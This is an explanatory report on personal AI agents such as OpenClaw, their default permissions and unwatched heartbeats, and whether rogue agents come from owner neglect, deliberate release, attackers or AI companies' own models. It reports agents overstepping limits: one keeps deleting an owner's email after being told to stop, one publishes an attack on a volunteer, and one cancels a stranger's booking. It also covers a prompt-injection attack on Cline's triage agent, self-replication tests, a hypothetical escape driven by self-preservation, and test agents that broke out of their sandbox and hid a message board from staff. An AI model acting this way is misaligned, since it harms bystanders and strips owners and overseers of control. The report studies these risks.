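# Personal AI agents that have an owner but little supervision, and whether they are a likely source of rogue AI

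## What a personal AI agent is and what its owner controls

A personal AI agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to act for one individual through that person's files, accounts and messaging apps. Unlike a chatbot, which answers and then waits for the next message, a personal agent can search its owner's email, run commands on a computer, send messages and start work on a timer while the owner is asleep. Hobbyists have built such programs since 2023, and they reached a wide audience in early 2026 with OpenClaw, a free program that anyone can install on a home computer.

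Each of these agents has an owner, the individual who set it up, pays for it and can switch it off. Some writers call this person the "operator". An owner can give the agent passwords, leave it running around the clock and check on it only occasionally. AI safety researchers worry about rogue agents, meaning agents that keep acting although no person or company directs them or can readily stop them. An agent might go rogue because someone released it on purpose or because its owner stopped checking on it. Judging which is more likely requires some knowledge of how these programs work and what their owners can control.

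### From a message to a command

In his running notes, *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes "Claws" as a category of agents that generally run on personal hardware, communicate through messaging apps, and can both follow direct instructions and schedule tasks. He took the word from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who coined it with OpenClaw in mind.

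OpenClaw runs as a background program called the Gateway, on a laptop, a spare Mac mini or a rented server. The Gateway holds the settings, the credentials and the connections to messaging services. The project's README, its introductory page, lists WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Google Chat, Signal, iMessage and others. For each decision, the Gateway calls a language model, usually one that a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI (the model provider) runs on its own servers. Owners can connect a ChatGPT or Claude subscription they already have, pay for each call, or run a model on their own hardware.

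In an example from the announcement of OpenClaw's version 2.0, the owner's brother messages to ask which iPad the owner bought for their father, and the owner tells the agent to find the answer and send it to him. The Gateway assembles a long text and sends it to the model. The text contains standing instructions, some of the owner's files, the conversation so far, the new request, and a list of tools the model may call. The model can only return text, but that text can include a request to use a tool, such as searching the mailbox for an Apple receipt. The Gateway runs the search, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The model now has the receipt and calls the messaging tool to send the answer. The loop ends when the model returns an answer with no tool call. A task like this takes a few rounds, while a large job can take hundreds, and the design doesn't require the owner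 to look at any of them.

In February 2026, Willison asked his installation which tools it had. It could read, write and edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), search the web, fetch pages and control a browser. Shell access matters most because a program that can run shell commands freely can do nearly anything the owner could do at the keyboard, including install more tools.

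A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the agent's continuity depends on plain text files that the Gateway pastes into the prompt. One of them, SOUL.md, describes the agent's personality and how it should behave. Others hold memories and a to-do list. Both the owner and the agent can edit these files, the owner in any text editor and the agent with its ordinary file tools. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the agent will rewrite its to-do list on request, and an owner can add a standing instruction to update the list whenever it goes stale. The agent's later actions then depend partly on what it wrote earlier.

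Owners extend the agent with skills, add-ons that supply instructions or tools for a particular task. Strangers write many of these skills and share them on ClawHub, a public site that attackers can also use to compromise agents.

### One heartbeat

OpenClaw runs continuously and acts without waiting for a new request from its owner. It does this through a heartbeat, a timer that wakes the agent at regular intervals to decide whether anything needs doing. The default interval is thirty minutes, or an hour for owners who connect through an Anthropic sign-in.

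When the heartbeat timer fires, the Gateway first checks whether to run the agent. If the agent is busy with another job, the Gateway skips this heartbeat and retries later. It also skips heartbeats outside the owner's active hours, but by default no such hours are set and the heartbeat runs all night. The Gateway then reads the to-do list, a file called HEARTBEAT.md. If the file contains only headings and blank lines, the Gateway stops there, which saves the cost of a model call. The file can also give each task its own interval, such as every thirty minutes for the inbox and every two hours for the calendar, and then the Gateway sends the agent only the tasks that are due.

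If something is due, the Gateway sends the model a fixed prompt. The default instructions are to read HEARTBEAT.md, follow it strictly, leave old tasks from earlier chats alone, and reply "HEARTBEAT_OK" if nothing needs attention. This is a full agent turn, so the model can read mail, run commands and change files, by default for up to ten minutes. If the reply is HEARTBEAT_OK, the Gateway discards it, along with up to 300 characters of accompanying text. If the reply is an alert, the default delivery destination is "none", so the owner isn't notified even if the agent has already acted.

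The browser interface hides heartbeat prompts and replies that only acknowledge them, and heartbeats don't appear in the list of background tasks. To find out what happened overnight, an owner has to check the session transcript, which can still contain the exchange, or run a one-line command that shows the last heartbeat.

An agent that wakes every thirty minutes does so 48 times a day, including 16 times while its owner sleeps for eight hours. At ten minutes per wake-up, it could work unattended for up to eight hours a day. If the owner only reads a summary each evening, they will learn of a mistake made at a random time twelve hours later on average, after about 24 more wake-ups that may have built on it. Even this assumes that the agent, which writes the summary, mentions the mistake.

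Forty-eight is a ceiling, though. OpenClaw's *HEARTBEAT.md template* is empty apart from comments, and an empty file makes no model calls, so an owner who keeps the template and adds nothing has an agent that sleeps through every beat. (Deleting the file has the opposite effect: the heartbeat runs and the model decides for itself what to do.)

By default, each OpenClaw heartbeat carries the whole conversation history, which can reach about 100,000 tokens, the word fragments by which providers bill. At that size, 48 heartbeats a day use 4.8 million tokens. OpenClaw has two settings that reduce this, and both are initially off. One starts every heartbeat in a fresh session with no history, which cuts a run to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens. The other leaves out every standing file except HEARTBEAT.md. If an owner turns on both to save money, the agent runs each heartbeat without its personality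 file or anything the owner told it earlier in chat.

### From Warelay to OpenClaw 2.0

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, saved the first version of the code on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay, short for "WhatsApp Relay". It sent, received and automatically answered WhatsApp messages. Willison traced the later names through the project's file history: Clawdis on 3 December, by which time it was a gateway for AI agents, then Clawdbot on 4 January 2026, Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw on 30 January. By mid-February, 196,000 users of GitHub, the site where programmers share code, had bookmarked it.

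On 15 February Steinberger joined OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenClaw would live on in a foundation with OpenAI's support (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberger*). That foundation, an American non-profit with a full-time staff, was running by the summer. Its independence from OpenAI is debatable, because OpenClaw's announcement of the foundation names OpenAI as a major donor, and Steinberger, who leads a team at OpenAI, still makes the technical decisions. But the code carries the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and alter it, so no company could now recall OpenClaw.

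The scale is large by any count (the foundation reports 4.5 million new claws a week), and the software changes quickly. Steinberger and the other maintainers put out 106 releases in 230 days, paused for nearly seven weeks, then released version 2.0 at the end of August 2026, with contributions from 933 people. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) lists changes to installation, memory, skills, automations and security. The main aim was to make setup easier. The installer now looks for subscriptions and models already on the computer, and a new owner finishes setup by chatting with the agent. Later releases have added more features, including full backups in OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026).

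OpenClaw had forerunners. In the spring of 2023, AutoGPT and BabyAGI ran a language model in a loop, working toward a goal through a task list the model wrote for itself, but they mostly repeated steps without making progress. In early 2025, OpenAI's Operator could use a web browser for a person, and Anthropic's Claude Code could edit files and run commands on a programmer's machine, asking permission as it went. United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* therefore slightly overstates OpenClaw's novelty when it presents it as the first autonomous agent to leave the research lab. OpenClaw was new in combining a timer, a messaging app and the owner's real accounts, and in working well enough that people kept it switched on.

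Smaller rivals followed within weeks. Karpathy picked out NanoClaw, which runs everything in sealed containers by default and has a core of about 4,000 lines of code, few enough for one person to read. Others include nanobot, ZeroClaw, IronClaw, PicoClaw and Nous Research's Hermes Agent. NVIDIA's NemoClaw combines OpenClaw with NVIDIA's own models and a secure runtime. Large companies then built hosted versions, which run on the company's computers. ClawBeat's *The tech battle to build your AI assistant* (2026), a machine-written digest of an Axios story, lists Instinct, Grok Bot, Meta's Muse and a rebuilt Siri from Apple. OpenAI announced always-on agents called Dots at the end of September, according to ClawBeat's *The Battle to Be Your Personal AI Agent Is Here* (2026), a similar digest of a WIRED story. Both the owner and the company running it can stop a hosted agent, but usually only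 the owner can easily stop a self-hosted one.

### What a default installation permits

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* says that the assistant can run arbitrary shell commands, read and write files, use the network, and message anyone on the channels its owner has connected.

One barrier that could stand between the model and the owner's computer is a sandbox, a sealed-off environment meant to keep commands from affecting the rest of the computer. OpenClaw has a sandbox, but it is off by default. When an owner turns it on, it covers commands, file access and, optionally, the browser, but the Gateway still runs outside it. The developers describe it as an imperfect boundary that still limits the damage when the model "does something dumb".

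The other barrier is the permission prompt, a request that the owner approve an action before the agent takes it. OpenClaw's documentation page *Exec approvals* describes five modes for shell commands. "Deny" blocks them all. "Allowlist" runs only commands on a list that the owner has approved. "Ask" runs those and prompts for anything else. "Auto" sends unlisted commands to an automatic reviewer, which can allow the command once, refuse it or pass the question to a human. "Full" runs everything without asking and is the default on the owner's own machine. A setting that lets the agent act without permission prompts is called a bypass mode, and OpenClaw's is named YOLO mode.

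The developers call this default "intentional UX", a deliberate choice about the user's experience. They designed OpenClaw for one trusted person on that person's own machine. Their argument is that this person may run any command there without asking anybody, and the agent stands in for that person. The argument holds as long as the agent does what its owner wants. When it doesn't, an approval prompt is the only way for an owner who isn't reading along to find out before the command runs.

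Whether the agent may run a command without asking its owner is separate from whether it has the command tool at all. In March 2026, OpenClaw (2026) began starting new local installations on a "messaging" profile, which leaves out the broad coding and system tools until the owner adds them. It is not clear that this still holds, because in September the developers wrote in OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* that commands run on the host without prompts "out of the box". Either way, once the agent has the shell tool, which the more interesting uses need, it can run commands without asking.

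The default protections mostly guard against outsiders. According to OpenClaw's README, the Gateway accepts connections only from the same computer unless the owner sets up a login, and a stranger who messages the agent has to go through a pairing step. Anyone the owner lets in can use all of the agent's powers, so a friend in a group chat can, in effect, run commands on the owner's computer.

OpenClaw both loosened and tightened its defaults during 2026. In January, its *Exec approvals* (2026) page compared approvals to a safety interlock for letting a sandboxed agent run commands on the real machine. By April, the page described running without approvals as "now the default host behavior", and if a prompt was needed and nobody could be reached, the command ran anyway. By July, according to the same page, the default in that situation was to refuse. At the end of March, OpenClaw (2026) had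 also begun blocking skills that its scanner flagged as dangerous, and it added the automatic reviewer around June. According to OpenClaw's release notes, version 2.0 let owners see which recurring automations had standing permission to run a command and how often each had used it, and revoke that permission.

OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026) shows that in January, heartbeat alerts went by default to whichever contact the owner had last used. By July, the default was to send them to no one, presumably because the developers wanted to avoid sending people many messages at night. Most of the tightening over these months restricted what gets into the agent or helped owners who had already chosen to be careful be more so. The two defaults that determine what an ordinary owner sees, the prompt before a command and the message after a heartbeat, were both off after these changes.

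### From a governed agent to a rogue one

An owner can stop or restrict the agent by shutting down the Gateway, unplugging the machine, setting the heartbeat interval to zero, editing the files, or switching the shell to "deny". Cancelling the account with the model provider leaves the Gateway with no model to call, and changing a password shuts the agent out of that service. These controls all require access to the machine or to an account. Asking the agent to stop is a much weaker control. In February 2026, an owner named Summer Yue sent several messages from a phone telling the agent to stop deleting Yue's email. The agent continued, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it.

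Yue was at least watching the agent. From here on, supervision means that a person notices what an agent does in time to stop or undo it. A loosely held agent is a personal agent whose owner could stop it but does not follow what it does. Deliberate release means starting an agent with the intention that nobody control it. Four cases show where these terms fall on the range from governed to rogue.

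Agents that a company runs and monitors are among the most closely governed. OpenAI, for example, runs persistent agents like OpenClaw for its own work. It says it uses sandboxes, automatic review of actions, a separate identity for each agent so that staff can tell its actions from a person's, and logs that let staff see what the agent is doing. The software is much the same kind that hobbyists use, but OpenAI keeps the safeguards turned on and assigns people to monitor the agents.

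A hobbyist may also run an agent without reading its output. In February 2026 a GitHub account that appeared to belong to an OpenClaw agent offered a code change to matplotlib, a popular charting library. When a volunteer named Scott Shambaugh declined it, the account published an article attacking him. People dispute how much of this the agent did unprompted. Willison wrote at the time that it wasn't clear whether the owner was paying any attention. The owner later contacted Shambaugh anonymously, so someone could have stopped the agent all along. The agent was loosely supervised, but it was not rogue by the definition above.

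Suppose an owner sets up an agent on a rented server and loses the password. The hosting company and the model provider each bill a credit card every month, so the agent's heartbeat continues. The agent is not yet rogue, because the owner can still cancel the card, revoke the provider's key or write to the hosting company. But each of those steps depends on remembering that the agent exists and which accounts it uses. If the owner forgets or dies, the hosting company and the provider could still cut the agent off, but they have no reason to while the bills are paid on time. The agent would then keep running even though nobody decided that it should and it did nothing clever to make that happen.

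The fourth owner sets up the same server, gives the agent some money and throws the password away on purpose. Technically, this agent may be in exactly the same position as the forgotten one. It may even be easier to stop, since people who release agents deliberately tend to want an audience, and a model provider that hears about it can close the account the same day. Whether an agent is rogue depends on whether anyone can still shut it down, not on what its owner intended. A released agent that calls a commercial model is still partly under the provider's control. One that runs a downloaded model on hardware paid for far in advance is much closer to being beyond anyone's control, and so is a forgotten agent with the same setup.

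## Four views of where rogue agents would come from

Some writers expect rogue agents to come from owners who stop paying attention. Others expect them to come from people who deliberately release an agent that nobody can stop. These two groups mostly disagree about how often each happens, since a forgotten agent and a deliberately released one can end up in the same position. Sceptics think that most of the alarming stories can be explained by human involvement or familiar security holes. Other researchers look mainly at the models that AI companies use and test in-house.

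Nobody seems to have compared all four views. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) come nearest in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They consider both people who deliberately release self-copying agents and agents that escape without anyone's help, but not owners who simply don't supervise their agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, covers persistent agents on the open internet, but it assumes that an organisation governs at least one agent in each interaction and leaves out dealings between two consumers' agents. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on spotting loss of control from public information, mentions agents that work across several platforms with nobody overseeing all of their work, but develops other scenarios. The four cases below therefore combine arguments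 from several authors, who might not accept the result.

### Neglect

One view is that rogue agents would come from neglect. Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib volunteer whom an agent's account had attacked, wrote in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that owners start these agents and leave, "coming back in a week to see what it's been up to". A mistake can therefore grow for a week before the owner checks, and the first person to notice it is probably a stranger. By then the software was on hundreds of thousands of personal computers, and Shambaugh pointed out that no central company could shut the agents down.

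An agent can also go rogue without a malicious owner. 12 Grams of Carbon's *Tech Things*, an essay on the same incident, reprints the agent's personality file, which its author considers very tame. The file contains some bluster about being a programming god but no instruction to harm anybody. The owner supervised the agent only through replies of five to ten words. If a mild file and a distracted owner are enough for an agent to publicly attack a stranger, everyone with a similar setup is taking the same small risk, and with enough owners, somebody's agent will go wrong every month.

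Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, describe how an agent could go beyond misbehaving and become one that nobody can stop. The owner dies, or loses the keys, or belongs to an online collective whose members gradually leave. The agent earns money and pays its own bills, so it keeps running. Nobody monitors or corrects it, so its behaviour drifts unnoticed and the drift accumulates. After a while the agents still running are the ones whose behaviour happens to bring in money, whatever their owners asked for. Hu and Fangting call such agents "feral", after domestic animals that have gone wild. They write that every domesticated species has produced a feral population, "not by intention but by leakage". They add that feral animals do harm without anything being wrong with them. Free-ranging cats, for example, kill between 1.3 and 4 billion birds a year in the United States.

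The paper is a work of speculative design, built around an invented technical standard dated 2035 that would require every agent to have a human owner and an heir. A bigger problem for the neglect view is that its agents run on blockchains, networks of thousands of computers designed so that no single party can halt them, and some keep their passwords in sealed hardware that even the person who started them can't open. A typical OpenClaw agent runs on a laptop or a Mac mini and stops when the bank card that pays for it expires. For neglect to produce an agent like Hu and Fangting's, the owner must first choose infrastructure that resists shutdown, and someone who does that has already gone partway toward releasing the agent on purpose.

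The neglect view therefore applies to ordinary personal agents only if the bills keep being paid by accident or the agent sets up a copy of itself somewhere its owner doesn't know about. Such copying is more plausible than it sounds, because only a few small text files distinguish one agent from another.

### Deliberate release

A personal agent runs on its owner's money and accounts, and people who expect deliberate release take this dependence seriously. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, sort agents into four levels according to how much of it they have shed:

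- At level 1, where nearly all agents are today, the agent stops when the owner ends the program or revokes its passwords.
- At level 2, the agent earns at least as much as it spends on model calls, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. It still sits on one host, and the host can switch it off.
- At level 3, it can also start copies of itself on new hosts. Shutting down one copy no longer matters much if new ones appear faster than people take old ones down.
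- At level 4, it also revises its own tools and strategies when platforms change their rules.

Someone who wants an unstoppable agent will try to make it earn money, rent servers and copy itself. Qu and colleagues call the result "launch and detach". An owner who forgets about an agent is unlikely to have set it up to do these things.

Air and colleagues add that an agent escaping on its own faces barriers that a person releasing one does not. An agent that runs on a company's private model would have to steal or rebuild the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and find enough hardware to run them. A person can choose a model that anyone may download, and rent hardware for the smaller ones at one or two dollars an hour. Air and colleagues also report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, saw no spontaneous attempts at self-copying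 in its evaluations, although models' success rate on its tests of self-copying ability rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. In other laboratories, models have tried to copy themselves, but usually in situations researchers had built to provoke this.

Qu and colleagues think people might want such an agent for money, because an agent that can move between hosts survives when a platform suspends its account, or out of curiosity. They note that Bitcoin and the World Wide Web also began as experiments, and that an anonymous experimenter has little to fear from the law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists other motives: malice, the belief that people should have less control over AI, and emotional attachment to an AI system. According to the report, nobody knows how common these motives are, or whether the people who have them could carry out their plans. *The 2026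 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts deliberate release among the ways to lose control, but does not estimate how likely it is.

The money argument seems weaker than the others. Qu and colleagues themselves expect the first self-funding agents to share a wallet with their developer or pay the developer a cut, because developers want to be paid. With a shared wallet, the developer can cut off the agent's funds. People who release agents for profit therefore have a reason to keep control of them, which leaves complete release to experimenters, ideologues and vandals, who are presumably fewer. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), a forecast of how many AI systems might have minds, similarly predicts relatively few "free agents" because, given the risks, most people won't build them without a clear justification. Qu and colleagues answer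 that a handful of agents could still matter a great deal if they copy themselves, as early computer viruses did.

Michael Dalton, a researcher at OpenAI, expects attackers to deploy groups of hacking agents intentionally in the near future, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*. Such agents would be dangerous, but they would not be rogue while the attackers were directing them. They would become rogue only if the attackers lost control of them or abandoned them, and a deliberate release would then have become a case of neglect.

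### People and ordinary security failures

When an agent's account publishes something alarming, outsiders can read the text but not the instructions behind it. Daniel Feenberg raised this objection in a comment under *Malicious AI* (2026), a post about the matplotlib affair on Bruce Schneier's security blog, writing that we don't know the agent was autonomous "unless we see the prompt". The owner has since described the instructions, but is anonymous and has an obvious interest in appearing to have done very little. Even *12 Grams of Carbon*, which accepts the neglect problem, concedes that the agents writing about overthrowing humanity on Moltbook, a social network for agents, had prompts telling them to post there, and that people were almost certainly steering some of what they wrote.

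An attacker, rather than the owner, may be behind an agent's behaviour. Krebs on Security (2026) describes an incident that the security firm grith.ai analysed. Cline, which makes an AI coding tool, had set up an agent to sort incoming problem reports, and any GitHub user could start it by filing one. On 28 January an attacker filed a report whose title contained an instruction to install a particular package. This method, in which an agent reads text and wrongly obeys it as an instruction, is called prompt injection. The attacker then used several other weaknesses to get a malicious package into Cline's official nightly release. A person chose the target, planned the attack and used the agent to get in.

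Personal agents are especially vulnerable to this. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* uses Simon Willison's phrase "lethal trifecta" for a program that can see private data, reads text from strangers and can send messages out. An assistant that handles someone's email needs all three to be useful.

On this view the remedies are familiar too. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* describes running a coding agent in a sandbox, without real user data, and not watching it closely. If the result is bad, the programmer deletes that copy and starts again. This works well for coding, where the work does nothing until somebody accepts it. It works badly for an agent whose job is to send messages or pay bills, and OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default anyway. The newsletter essay *Much Ado About Autonomy*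 argues more generally that nearly every agent gets its passwords and permissions from a person, who usually holds an account with a model provider, so in most cases there is somebody to trace.

No single author combines all of this into the claim that rogue agents are a distraction, and two facts count against that claim. According to Axios, people set the objective in dozens of AI breaches, but the agents improvised how to reach it. An Australian asked an agent for a better place on a gym's waiting list, and the agent cancelled a stranger's booking, which the user had not told it to do.

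The other difficulty is that an ordinary security failure can end in a rogue agent. The security company Palo Alto Networks warns that an agent with persistent memory can store a planted instruction and act on it much later. If the attacker has lost interest by then, the agent is carrying out the instruction with nobody directing it.

### AI companies' own models

AI companies have their strongest models before anyone else does, and they use agents built on those models for their own work. If escaping takes skill, these agents are the most likely to succeed.

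METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it had access to the companies' most capable internal models. It assessed the agents' means (what they were able to do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would let them succeed). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one highly robust, and it expected that to change substantially within months. The companies could have withdrawn from the exercise without this becoming public, and METR says it held back some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and did not consider important, but it stands by its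 conclusion.

*Signals in the Noise* describes a hypothetical escape. After a company makes a routine change to the way it rewards its agent, the agent begins to favour its own survival, and it faces an evaluation that might get it modified or shut down. Researchers notice that it is using too much computing power and try to isolate it, but by then several copies are running elsewhere. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed an incident that resembled part of this scenario. Agents under test had got out of their sealed environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites that case and one at the UK AI Security Institute from the same month as recent loss-of-control incidents.

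METR's term covers agents that nobody knows about, but those may still be easy to stop once found. Unlike a hobbyist, a company that finds a hidden agent on its own servers owns the machine, the model and the account, and can shut them all down at once. An escaped copy of a very large model would also need specialised hardware, which is harder to hide than a rented server that makes calls to somebody else's model. However, Axios reports that OpenAI's agents spent weeks exploiting the company's testing systems before they reached Hugging Face, and that staff once wiped the agents' hidden message board without knowing it existed. So a company may take a long time to discover a hidden agent.

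### Counting rogue agents

The views are easier to compare with one formula:

rogue agents present at a time = number of agents × chance per month of leaving control × months they last

It works like the population of a hospital. If ten patients arrive each month and each stays for two months, the hospital has about twenty patients at a time. This relation, called Little's law, holds on average as long as arrivals and departures are steady.

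Suppose, for illustration, that people deliberately release ten agents a month that escape control, and that there are 300,000 loosely held agents. If rogue agents from both sources last equally long, neglect would account for as many of them as deliberate release when ten loosely held agents, or one in 30,000, go rogue each month.

An escape risk of one in 30,000 a month is too small to make any one owner change a setting, since an agent would run for 2,500 years on average before escaping. It is also too small to detect in a laboratory. To be 95 percent confident that the true risk is lower, researchers would have to watch about 90,000 agent-months without an escape, or a hundred agents for 75 years. The absence of spontaneous attempts in the UK AI Security Institute's evaluations is reassuring about typical behaviour but provides very little evidence about an event this rare.

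The break-even point depends on the assumptions. With three million loosely held agents, it falls to one in 300,000. If released agents last six times as long as neglected ones, which is plausible because somebody built them to last, it rises to one in 5,000.

"Leaving control" also needs a careful definition. In the United States, roughly two in every thousand people in their thirties die each year, or about one in 6,000 each month. If owners of loosely held agents die at that rate, 300,000 agents would lose about 50 owners a month, five times the number in the example. This is weaker evidence for the neglect view than it appears, because most of those agents would stop within weeks, when a relative closes the bank account or unplugs the computer. The rest don't count as rogue while a provider can still cut them off, and the same is true of released agents that call a commercial model.

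Copying affects the number of rogue agents more than anything else. Suppose ten rogue agents arrive each month and people take each one down after two months on average. The population then settles at twenty. If each agent also starts one copy every four months, it settles at forty. If agents start copies faster than people take them down, which is the condition that Qu and colleagues give for level 3, the population keeps growing. It then hardly matters whether neglect or release supplies more agents per month, since the copies of a single successful agent from either source could outnumber all the others.

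The formula doesn't account for how much damage each agent could do. An AI company's experimental model that is good at hacking could do more harm in a day than a thousand abandoned email assistants could in a year. So even if most rogue agents come from elsewhere, the AI-company view could still be right about where the most dangerous ones come from.

### Where the views part

Most of the disagreement comes down to six questions of fact.

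- How many personal agents are there? Shambaugh wrote of hundreds of thousands of computers, while *Agents Unleashed* reports millions of installations within a few days of OpenClaw's becoming popular. An installation may not be running, and a running agent may have a careful owner.
- How closely do owners watch them? The neglect view needs owners who come back after a week. If most check daily, or keep the agent in a sandbox where little can go wrong, the number of loosely held agents is much smaller.
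- Whose acts are they? If people write or order most of what agents appear to do unprompted, the known incidents are poor evidence that agents go wrong through neglect.
- Who can seize an agent? *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports ten substantial vulnerabilities from a two-week experiment with autonomous agents. An unwatched agent that outsiders can easily take over may get a new master long before it has none.
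- How long would an agent last without its owner? An agent that dies with its owner's bank card adds little to the total, however often it happens.
- Can anyone make owners care? Shortly after the attack on Shambaugh, The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reported that the agent was still active on GitHub and that nobody had claimed it. Legal responsibility or better default settings might reach a careless owner. Qu and colleagues doubt that the law would deter people who release agents out of ideology or malice, and for those the pressure would have to fall on model providers and hosting companies.

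## How many such agents there are and how closely they are watched

Nobody keeps a register of personal agents. Anyone can install OpenClaw without telling its makers, and an agent on a home laptop leaves few traces for outsiders to count. Researchers have instead counted control pages reachable from the public internet, downloads, the text that agents send to language models, and accounts on websites built for agents. For OpenClaw alone, the totals range from about twenty thousand to several million.

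### Internet scans

The most quoted figures come from companies that send a request to every public internet address and record which ones return OpenClaw's control page. Agents found this way are called exposed instances.

How much a scan can find depends on whether OpenClaw accepts outside connections by default. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that the program accepts connections only from its own machine, which is consistent with OpenClaw's own documentation. Cruz, in *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, also writes that owners who want access from anywhere have to choose a different setting and then get past two error messages. A scan therefore finds mainly the agents whose owners went to some trouble to make them reachable. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) disagrees about the default, reporting that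 the control page is open to the whole network.

A Censys scan counted 21,639 exposed instances of OpenClaw on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. The scan searched for pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control". The project was renamed OpenClaw on 30 January, so the scan presumably missed agents that already used the new name.

The security company Bitsight scanned a single port (a numbered channel on which a program listens) every day from 27 January to 8 February and found more than 30,000 distinct instances in total. Fewer than 30,000 may have been online on any given day, and an agent that moved to a new address could be counted twice.

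A third company, SecurityScorecard, found 40,214 instances on 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. That is 1.4 instances per address, so the number of owners was probably well below 40,214. SecurityScorecard's live count passed 135,000 within the month, The Register reported in *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*. Penligent, a security vendor, cites a later report of more than 220,000. It isn't clear how quickly SecurityScorecard removes offline agents from its live count.

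The two counts that differ most both come from searches of data from the company Censys. Claw Times reported that Etay Maor of Cato Networks looked up OpenClaw on Censys during an interview at a security conference in late March and got almost half a million instances, up from 230,000 the week before. But CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) gives 63,070 for 31 March. CyberDesserts published its search terms, which covered four ports and required a software fingerprint that matched OpenClaw and a reply within the previous day or so. Maor's terms are not public, but a looser search that also picked up old records or other programs on the same port would explain the gap. CyberDesserts notes that counts from two scanning tools can differ by a factor of 1,000 on the same day, depending on what they accept as a match.

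CyberDesserts also concludes that exposure fell by 53 percent between February and the end of March. It compares SecurityScorecard's figure of 135,000 with Censys's 63,070, so some or all of the fall could come from using a different company's figure.

The largest totals come from a public watch list of exposed instances. *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* (AI Insight Log) reports 250,586 entries on the list, and *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard* (fanweixiao) reports 605,904. Each entry has a field for whether the instance is active, which suggests that some of the listed instances are not. The watch list's page also advertises a service for running agents securely, which a high count helps to sell.

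The latest count, again from Censys, is more than 54,000 exposed OpenClaw control panels, from data up to July 2026 (Sabin, 2026, *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*). That is close to the count from the strict search in March and suggests a slow decline. For comparison, the same Censys report gives 113,926 for n8n, a program that connects apps and automates tasks between them (Hinton, 2026, *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw*).

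All of these scans miss agents behind a home router or a private tunnel. *Agents Unleashed* reports that Mac mini computers sold out as hobbyists bought them to run agents around the clock, and hardly any of those agents would show up. Scans are good at finding agents on rented servers, including servers that somebody rented for an afternoon's experiment and forgot. According to CyberDesserts, three Chinese cloud companies, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, hosted about half of the exposed instances in March, when crowds were attending installation events outside Tencent's headquarters. Some scanned instances have no ordinary owner because they are decoys that security researchers set up to see who attacks them.

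### Downloads, users and tokens

OpenClaw's weekly downloads from npm, the main site for JavaScript packages, peaked above 1.5 million in mid-March and had fallen back to their pre-boom level by the end of August, according to Huxiu's *OpenClaw 2.0发布难阻用户流失，龙虾之父困于浪潮* (2026). These figures count updates as well as new installations, and the maintainers were publishing about three releases a week at the time of the peak. If every owner had installed every release, 1.5 million downloads would have come from about 465,000 installations. The number would be higher if owners updated less often, and lower if some downloads came from automated test systems, which download a fresh copy on every run.

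The OpenClaw foundation reports 4.5 million new claws a week, three times the npm peak. At that rate, if half a million claws are running at any time, Little's law gives an average lifetime of about nineteen hours. Either most of them are trials and tests that people delete the same day, or the foundation is counting something other than agents that people keep.

Published user numbers are no more reliable. *ASTELD*, a comparison of agent platforms by Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), repeats April figures from tracking websites of more than 3 million monthly users and more than 500,000 running instances. It also cites about 500,000 instances reachable from the internet in late March. Both instance counts can be right only if nearly every running agent is reachable from the internet, which is hard to believe given the default settings. Somebody may have relabelled Maor's number. The April figures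 also imply about six users per instance, although the program is made for one.

GitHub stars are an even worse measure, because a star takes one click and stays after the person who gave it loses interest. By late April, OpenClaw had more than 360,000 stars.

Model usage at least requires a running agent. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models and bills for them, publishes how much text each app sends through it. In early December 2026, its *OpenClaw* page showed 10.5 trillion tokens, apparently for one month, since the ten most used models that month accounted for 8.5 trillion. An agent that runs 48 heartbeats a day with a full history of 100,000 tokens uses 144 million tokens a month, so 10.5 trillion would be enough for about 73,000 such agents. If every owner had switched to fresh sessions at 2,000 tokens each, the same total would be enough for 3.6 million.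 Both estimates leave out the tokens owners use when they talk to their agents, and everyone who connects a ChatGPT or Claude subscription or pays a provider directly.

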